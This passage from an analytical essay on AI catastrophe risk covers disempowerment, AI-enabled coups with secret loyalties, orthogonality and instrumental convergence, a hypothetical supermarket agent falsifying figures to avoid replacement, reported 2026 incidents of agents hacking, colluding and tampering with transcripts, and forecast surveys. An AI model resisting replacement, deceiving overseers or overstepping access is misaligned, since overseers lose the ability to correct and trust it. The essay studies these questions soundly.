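States depend on people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments have often expanded schooling and political rights because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its income from a source such as oil and can ignore its citizens more easily. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it.

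Their argument about culture is less familiar. Customs and ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human believers. A minor example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

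These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would speed up automation and bring in more money.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe form of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or where society is heading. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to get basic necessities even though the economy is very rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Both forms require people's share of economic power to keep shrinking, but absolute disempowerment also requires that nobody redistribute the wealth or protect the resources people live on. The strongest objections are to this additional condition.

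### Ownership, votes and regulation

One objection is that people would own the AI systems. These systems can't legally own property, so the profits they generate would go to shareholders, who could live well without wages and spend the money as they liked.

Most people own few shares, however, and would depend on others to share the profits with them. Kulveit and colleagues add that owners may come to have control in name only if the systems make decisions too quickly, and in too much detail, for anyone to follow. This argument is only partly convincing, because an investor who doesn't understand a fund's trades can still take her money out if courts enforce her rights. As long as they do, a small group of very rich owners is a more likely danger than an economy that belongs to AI.

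Citizens could also vote to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. A government that depends on workers has to worry about strikes. Citizens who depend on government payments and contribute nothing the government needs have little to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop paying them.

There has never been a state that needed almost none of its citizens, so history doesn't show how one would behave, though two examples offer some comfort. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians court them because they vote. However, pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still needs nurses, tax inspectors and soldiers.

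Regulation could keep people in particular jobs, for instance by requiring human soldiers or human managers. To explain why such rules might fail, Kulveit and colleagues point to lobbying, such as the tobacco industry's decades of influence on laws and attitudes, and to competition between countries. A country that keeps people in charge of its army might fear losing to one that doesn't. But regulation can survive competition. Many countries have kept their bans on child labour although some of their rivals had cheaper workers.

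*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, common in gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Those people might interrupt it. Local opposition has already stopped data centres in the United States, and mass unemployment would presumably provoke much more resistance than high electricity bills. The gradual scenario therefore depends on voters staying passive while they could still win. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that each step would bring real benefits, and that by the time the harm was obvious, people would have less to bargain with.

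### Coups that need fewer people

Throughout history, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed a lot of help. Officers had to move troops, soldiers had to obey them, and officials had to keep collecting taxes afterwards. Chan and colleagues argue that automating important state functions could reduce the human cooperation needed to seize power.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it. If 500 people have to know, the chance that nobody talks is less than 1%. If only ten have to know, it is about 90%. The true figures would differ, because real conspirators choose people they trust and one person's doubts can spread to the others. Still, a plot that can do without most of its human members has far fewer people who could betray it.

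The researcher Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, has worked out how such a coup might happen. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes. In a military coup, the plotters subvert existing armed forces. If those forces rely on AI-controlled weapons, the plotters may need access to the software more than the loyalty of thousands of soldiers. A private group could instead build its own AI-controlled forces. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other institutions that limit his power, perhaps by replacing officials who would have refused to help.

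Davidson also warns of secret loyalties. Somebody who helps develop a system could train it to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. A government might then buy the system for its army or civil service without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. Chan and colleagues recommend publishing the official instructions given to government AI. That would help against an openly biased system but wouldn't necessarily reveal a hidden loyalty.

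In all these cases, a few humans would be in charge, not AI, so this would be misuse that ends in disempowerment. The new rulers might be harder to remove than earlier dictators, who had to keep their generals satisfied.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that using AI to stage a coup would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust AI with the weapons, and they would have few loyal humans to keep it in check. The commenter adds that if the systems did hand power back to the plotters, that would at least be a sign that alignment was working.

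This danger depends on how far governments automate. A ruler can't replace soldiers with software while the army still needs thousands of people to fly, fuel and repair its equipment. Governments could also require military systems to refuse illegal orders, or require approval from several institutions before the systems use force. Chan and colleagues suggest giving citizens and the different branches of government their own capable AI tools, so that the executive isn't alone in having them. These safeguards would be much easier to set up before governments automate than afterward.

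### Could one actor get too far ahead?

Both coups and wars raise the question of whether one actor could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He uses the word singleton for a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. That authority could be an AI system, a dictator or a democratic world government, so a singleton could be good or bad.

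An actor can have an enormous advantage without creating a singleton. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders and voters had other aims. A misaligned system might have less restraint, but it would still have to turn its lead into control over territory and people.

Technology also spreads, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and companies publish models that anyone can download. Chan and colleagues accept that this could help preserve checks on power, and they cite a May 2026 estimate that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace of progress, a four-month lead is rarely enough for one group to dominate others.

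A lead of a few months might be decisive in an intelligence explosion. If progress became ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would be missing the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one this way, particularly in cyberspace. They believe existing checks work only while no one actor "can vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

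Software would spread less evenly than the four-month figure suggests, because a country can copy a model without having the chips to run millions of copies. A company could also keep its best systems for internal use, so outsiders wouldn't know how large its lead was. However, a country with nuclear missiles doesn't need to match its rival's AI to deter an attack. The rival would have to be confident of disabling nearly all of those missiles, and it could lose several cities if it were wrong.

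The belief that a decisive lead is possible may itself be dangerous. A country that expects its rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack or threaten it before that happens, a risk that Chan and colleagues list. This could lead to war even if the rival's lead would have been harmless.

The spread of AI among many rivals makes a singleton less likely, but it does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which competition drives.

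### Is capability the same as power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this discussion starts from a confusion. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that their 2025 essay presents AI as a general-purpose technology in the tradition of electricity, the car and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion piece, calls this a very weak claim. They want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies.

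Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), write that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts and propose replacing them with capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. A modern engineer is more powerful than a Roman one because she has computers, machines, textbooks and a company behind her, not because she has a better brain. By the same reasoning, a brilliant AI system has little power unless somebody connects it to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons. Organisations can limit those connections, for example by giving each program access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs like the circuit breakers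 in a house.

This is a strong objection to arguments that infer world domination directly from test scores. In the debating experiments, for example, AI beat every group of human persuaders, but the researchers had to supply the audience, the chat platform and the participants' pay.

The objection is weaker against arguments that explain how AI would get the tools. People already let AI agents use computers, write programs and spend money because this makes the agents more useful. If power comes from tools, a society that keeps giving AI systems better tools is giving them power. Supervision also costs money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with less of it to outcompete those with more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Both predictions depend on how much access organisations will give AI, and so far there is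 less evidence about that than about what AI can do.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about misleading benchmarks and slow adoption, but argues that they understate AI's impact. Slow adoption could still lead to a very large change. It would give people more time to notice that they are losing influence, though they would still have to use that time.

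Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose keeping advanced AI in a few trusted hands, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient. Wide access is a good defence against coups, since a plot is harder to carry out when courts, newspapers and rival companies have systems as good as the plotters'. It is a poor defence against engineered viruses, because every additional owner of a capable model is another place where an attacker could get help. Governments will probably have to decide who gets access separately for different abilities. A model that helps a newspaper examine the budget could be available to everyone, even if the best tools for designing viruses are not.

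## Would AI systems turn such power against people?

People could lose control of their society without any AI system working against them, for example by handing it over gradually. But AI systems would seize power only if their aims conflicted with what people want. The usual argument for expecting such conflicts rests on two theses, whose standard form comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012).

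### Goals and the means to reach them

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. (A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake.) Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligence could therefore use all its abilities to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a system with an urgent desire to be stupid, which would soon lose its intelligence.

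Some philosophers would call such goals irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom doesn't dispute that this may be irrational, but he points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, the skill that would make an AI system effective.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from this modest claim about possibility to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, because companies don't pick goals at random. The thesis is a reason not to assume that a clever enough system would automatically be kind, but we can't use it to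 estimate how often developers will fail to make a system kind.

The other thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that capable agents with very different final goals have some of the same reasons for action. Whatever its final goal, such an agent will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, and gains better technology and more resources. Bostrom claims this for a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. More intelligence doesn't always help, for example. A sea squirt larva swims around until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Gathering resources may also do an agent more harm than good if it has poor technology or strong rivals.

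### From food waste to a conflict

Suppose a supermarket chain puts an AI agent in charge of ordering and tells it to minimise the amount of food the shops throw away. The agent orders less, and the shelves are empty by four in the afternoon. The managers decide to bring back their old software. This turns into a serious conflict only if six assumptions hold:

1. The goal is wrong. It leaves out something people care about, in this case full shelves. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, compare this difficulty to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.
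2. The goal lasts. The agent's aim covers next year's waste as well as today's order.
3. The agent understands its situation. It knows that the managers plan to replace it and what that would do to the amount of waste.
4. Nothing outweighs the goal. The agent gives too little weight to honesty or to the managers' right to decide.
5. The agent has an opportunity. It can do something to prevent its replacement, such as falsifying the sales figures, and the likely gain is worth the risk.
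6. The agent has enough power. The managers cannot undo what it has done.

A small calculation shows how the fifth assumption works. Say the agent expects to save 2,400 tonnes of food over the next two years if it stays in charge. The old software would save 400. If the agent resists and the managers catch it, they go back to ordering by hand and save nothing. With a probability p of getting away with it, resisting saves 2,400p tonnes on average, so it is better than giving in if

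2,400p > 400, or p > 1/6

An agent with a 10% chance of success would cooperate, while one with a 50% chance would resist, even if both had the same goal. So an agent's good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it would behave once strong. Bostrom warns against relying on an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal, since its behaviour could change as soon as its situation did.

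The fourth assumption matters just as much. If the agent valued accepting the managers' decision as highly as saving 3,000 tonnes of food, giving in would be worth 3,400 tonnes to it and resisting at most 2,400. It would never resist, however good its chances. Such a preference is easy to write down, but developers would have to build a system that really has it and keeps it through later training.

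Even an agent with a modest goal could keep using resources indefinitely. Bostrom considers one that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could count them again to be slightly more certain, then build better equipment to check the count, and continue forever if it had no reason to conserve resources. A developer could prevent this by giving the agent such a reason, but would have to anticipate the problem.

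Even if all six assumptions hold, they show only that a supermarket would end up with false sales figures. Carlsmith's argument has separate premises for how such conflicts would spread to nearly all of humanity. In their reconstruction of the standard scenario, Swoboda and colleagues include an intelligence explosion at this point, because the system would have to be far more capable than the people trying to stop it.

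### LeCun: no drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people associate the two because both helped our primate ancestors to reproduce, but that intelligence doesn't create the drive, any more than horns do. Orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy. In LeCun and Zador's view, AI systems have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one, because they didn't evolve by natural selection.

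LeCun holds this view even though he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

LeCun and Zador come close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis when they write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", but they deny that ordinary goals would lead to a struggle for power. Instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive for power, though. Bostrom gives the example of people who fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, without any instinct to do so. The supermarket agent would falsify its figures for a similar reason. A solitary, fruit-eating orangutan would gain very little by ruling other orangutans, so its peacefulness is weak evidence that an agent with a lot to gain would also be peaceful.

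LeCun made a stronger argument in an online debate with Stuart Russell. He said a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. If problems appeared, he argued, engineers could add restrictions, much as societies pass laws. Russell replied that companies already build systems around fixed objectives that turn out to be wrong, such as maximising clicks on social media.

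Both men want safeguards, and they mainly disagree about whether developers can get them right by trial and error. Trial and error works well for most products. For example, the supermarket's managers would notice the empty shelves within a day and change the goal. But it works badly if a system can hide the problem or block the correction, and the agent in the example has reason to do so once its chance of success exceeds one in six. LeCun's argument is therefore more convincing for today's systems than for much more powerful ones.

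The comparison with animals also misses a complication. Language models didn't evolve, but they learn from text written by people, who did. They can write convincingly as someone who is ambitious or afraid to die, though this doesn't settle whether a model would act on such a role outside a story.

### Müller and Cannon: two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see the wider situation. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who works out how to follow his orders, and general intelligence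 to a general who keeps asking which battles are worth fighting.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. If it knows nothing except Go, it cannot threaten anyone. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But a system able to think of those things should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon say that supporters of the argument have no good reason to assume the system could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

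In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the system could have both kinds of thought and still keep its goal. He argues that an agent comparing two goals has only its present goal to judge them by. A paperclip-making AI that considered preserving ecosystems instead would judge each option by how many paperclips it led to, and would nearly always keep making paperclips.

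He describes one exception. A stronger AI system threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first system adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The first system would agree because that gets it the most paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, presents counterexamples that depend on a system's environment. These refute a strong version of the thesis but not a weaker one.

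The system might also change its goal if it discovered that the goal was morally wrong. Häggström points out that this could happen only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical, but accepts that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal.

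The moral truth might not favour people either. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might conclude that it should replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

I think Häggström is right that being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee that an AI system will change it, let alone to one people would like. But people do sometimes give up their deepest aims after thinking about them, and nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will be more like people or more like the paperclip maker. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they could be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

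### Do trained models have fixed goals?

Both sides of that exchange mostly discuss systems with a clear final goal. Müller and Cannon quote Russell's summary that AI engineers have traditionally built "optimising machines" and fed objectives into them. Developers build language models somewhat differently. A model first learns to predict text. Then, as LeCun explains in his conversation with Manyika, people or automatic checks rate its answers, and training adjusts the model to give better-rated answers more often.

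The ratings shape what the model does, but that doesn't mean its goal is to get high ratings. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may grow up to share without caring about praise. Training might give a model many habits instead of a single aim, and different requests might bring out different habits. The same model can be a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in the next. A model without a fixed goal would have none to protect from its developers. LeCun also thinks a pure language model can't plan by searching for the best course of action, though he notes that some newer systems produce many possible answers and choose among them.

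The main reply is that a conflict doesn't require a permanent goal. An agent that works on a task for six hours has a goal for those six hours, even if the goal came from a user's message and disappears afterwards. Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to preserve themselves applies to any goal that extends into the future, so the agent would have a reason to avoid interruption until it finished.

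An agent like this would have much less reason than the supermarket agent to plan a long campaign for power. I think this makes a deliberate takeover by today's kind of model less likely, but it offers little protection against harm within a single task. It also offers less protection as companies let agents work alone for weeks or months. A model without stable goals would be unpredictable, so it could pass every safety test and still behave badly when given an unusual request.

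### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing roughly 1,200 of its agents on cybersecurity tasks that each agent was meant to complete alone. Chan and colleagues write that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. METR, which investigated, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how they were scored.

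Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured tests. In October the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

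OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA reports that the state also describes similar attacks on other organisations, including unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information. No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI says that it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its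 safeguards.

"Lost control" means less here than in arguments about catastrophe. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents acted without permission for more than two days, but there is no public report of agents that OpenAI was permanently unable to stop. The incidents show that AI systems can get past their restrictions for a while, and that their developers may be slow to notice.

### Misaligned systems or careless tests?

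These incidents can be read as early signs of misaligned systems that resist limits. The agents at OpenAI did more than use access that had been left open. They also cooperated when they were meant to work separately and tried to alter the evidence. Models from several companies behaved similarly, so a single bad design is unlikely to be the cause.

The other reading is that faulty instructions and careless set-up caused the incident. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, so it is less surprising that they hacked something. The state's case supports much of this reading. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable" and that the state blames a flawed testing environment. NPR says OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

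Each side in the lawsuit has a reason to prefer its own description. If the problem was a badly run test, OpenAI could have prevented it, which helps the state's case. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, referred to "misaligned model activity" and a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, which makes the company look less unusual.

The readings can both be true. Poor barriers explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried. And a system that follows badly written instructions into somebody else's computers is already misaligned in the ordinary sense, because nobody intended it to do that. The important question is whether the behaviour goes away when people fix the instructions. Some further tests would help to answer it:

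| Test | Result if the misalignment persists | Result if the set-up was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| State the limits clearly and repair the barriers | Agents keep looking for ways around them | Agents mostly stay inside them |
| Make extra access useless for the score | Agents still try to get it | Agents lose interest |
| Give agents ordinary work, such as bookkeeping | They overstep their authority there too | They rarely do |
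| Tell agents to stop halfway through | They delay, hide or resist | They stop |
| Compare agents that expect monitoring with agents that don't | Unmonitored agents behave worse | Both groups behave alike |

No single row would be conclusive. For instance, an agent with no plan beyond the current task might still behave worse without monitoring because it learned in training that only visible cheating lowers its score.

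The public evidence is mixed. Tampering with transcripts fits the first reading better, because it looks like an attempt to avoid correction. METR's finding about the scoring fits the second, because it suggests that the agents' aim was tied to the test. The GPT-6.1 Astra results are more worrying than another accident would have been, because they came after OpenAI had good reason to be careful. Still, the reports don't give enough detail to rule out that a model exceeded its authority because it misunderstood its limits.

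The details of the 80 or more cases in the complaint would help a great deal in deciding between the two readings. The second would look much stronger if most of the cases involved hacking tests with broken barriers, while the first would look much stronger if many happened during routine work under clear instructions. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the cases.

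On either reading, the Hugging Face incident weakly supports a limited form of instrumental convergence. Agents with the ordinary aim of doing well in a test sought information and access they weren't supposed to have. The support is weak because OpenAI had set them tasks in which gaining access was part of the job. The incident provides much less evidence about whether such agents would try to keep power after a test ended.

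### Signs that the risk is manageable

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, one of its 2026 models, as "low". Anthropic can examine the model's training and run tests that outsiders can't, but it also sells the model, so it has an interest in a low rating. Its assessment would be more credible if independent evaluators with the same access reached the same conclusion.

Someone can also accept the rating and still be seriously concerned about later systems. Hubinger, for example, thinks current models pose little risk but fears what later ones could do. In the supermarket example, the agent with a 10% chance of success is low-risk for now, but a more capable version with the same goal would not be.

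Automated alignment research offers a different kind of reassurance. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems produced better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did. In August 2026, automated researchers reportedly mitigated all ten alignment failures they were given. The agents' poor judgement in Kirgis and colleagues' test would have suggested a worse result. If the August result holds up, it strengthens the hope that safety research could keep pace with the development of new models.

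However, the automated researchers were told which ten failures to work on. Finding a failure that nobody has noticed is a different task, and it is even harder if the system has learned to hide it. Mitigating a failure may also only make it less common, without removing its cause. Chan and colleagues say that reliably using AI systems to oversee other AI systems is still an unsolved problem, and that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. A more demanding test would be to hide failures in several models, leave others unmodified, and see whether the automated researchers could identify the flawed ones.

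## How likely is catastrophe, and can anyone know?

A 10% chance of catastrophe came up repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, but the people who gave that figure were answering different questions. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger posted that the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). The median AI researcher in a survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, also answered 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on a panel from May and June 2026 gave 10% for one scenario. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) arrived at 10% for a much smaller disaster.

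| Who gave the figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (more than 10%) | Everyone dies | About September 2036 |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 |
| The 272 experts | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without further safeguards | Within five years |

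Although their figures match, these views are far apart. If everyone died by 2036, the events in the second and third rows would have happened too, so Hubinger must think those events are at least as likely. The median expert on the panel gave a 10% chance to a smaller catastrophe happening by 2100. The event in the last row requires only $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused, according to the figures Carlsmith used.

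Some of the differences between estimates are lost when people repeat the figures. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next World Cup, apparently merging Hubinger's "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the broadcaster TVW that the median AI researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone, if companies go on developing it, at about 10%. He left out disempowerment, which AI Impacts had included in its question.

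Other well-known estimates are vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, who gave a 10–25% chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither wording requires extinction. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

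### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. In the next round, in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. AI Impacts did not publish those results until September 2026, but the responses predate that summer's incidents.

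The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. A fairly small change of opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more, the median may be 5%, but if 51% do, it is at least 10%. In December 2024 the share was 51%, when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 it was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

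For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since their employers now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may also attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could raise or lower the risk figure, because someone who expects AI to become extremely capable may fear it more.

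The answers to these surveys depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answers implied a 50% chance by 2042. It also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098. The two events are very similar, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

The format of the answer can matter even more. According to a comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. That is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Many people evidently have no stable number in mind and base their answer on the scale researchers offer them.

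Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. The organisers had adapted the AI Impacts question, adding the word "unimpeded", but much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

### What forecasters answered

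The Forecasting Research Institute asks about events that people can later check. Its 2026 panel counted an event as a catastrophe if AI caused more than a tenth of the world's population to die within five years. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

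| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Disagreement about catastrophe is therefore partly disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

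Speed doesn't fully explain why forecasts differ. In the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while specialists put it at 3%, according to *The Extinction Tournament*. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who already disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

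Some of the newest estimates come from AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. The models learned from text in which people quote figures like these, so their agreement with the researchers' latest median is weak evidence for it.

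### What the number can mean

An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident by counting past ones. An astronomer can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the earth from its orbit and the margin of error. There are no past AI takeovers to count, and no tested theory predicts how likely one is, so any probability given for a takeover is a degree of belief. Someone who gives 10% thinks it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

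A degree of belief can still be wrong, and there are two ways to test it. One is to check whether it is consistent with the person's other beliefs. For example, nobody can sensibly think extinction by 2036 is more likely than extinction by 2100. The other is to check the person's record. If a forecaster has given each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them should have happened.

The record is of little use for extinction. If everyone dies, nobody is left to score the forecasts, and survival reveals very little. Suppose a person thinks that the superforecasters (0.4%) and the specialists (3%) are equally likely to be right. Survival until 2100 has a probability of 99.6% on the first view and 97% on the second. If it happens, that person's confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50% to

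0.996 / (0.996 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

So waiting 74 years would settle very little. Forecasters who predict elections well also might not predict extinction well. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites an analysis in which predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus were less accurate the longer the period they covered.

Forecasters can partly get around this by predicting smaller disasters. Harford describes a new project, involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if it happened at all, there was an even chance it would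 happen by 2035.

In ten years it should be clearer whether either group understands AI accidents. But even predicting every accident correctly would not show whether accidents grow into catastrophes. Panel members disagreed about whether early disasters would make governments act before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

### Should governments use these estimates?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one can reliably estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* first appeared in July 2024, and they republished it with a new preface in the autumn of 2026. If they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, anyone would ask for the evidence. They argue that people forget to do this with AI because most of the probabilities they meet come from a tested method,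 so a number looks more trustworthy than a vague fear. Estimates of extinction have no such method behind them, and the people who make them may be guessing.

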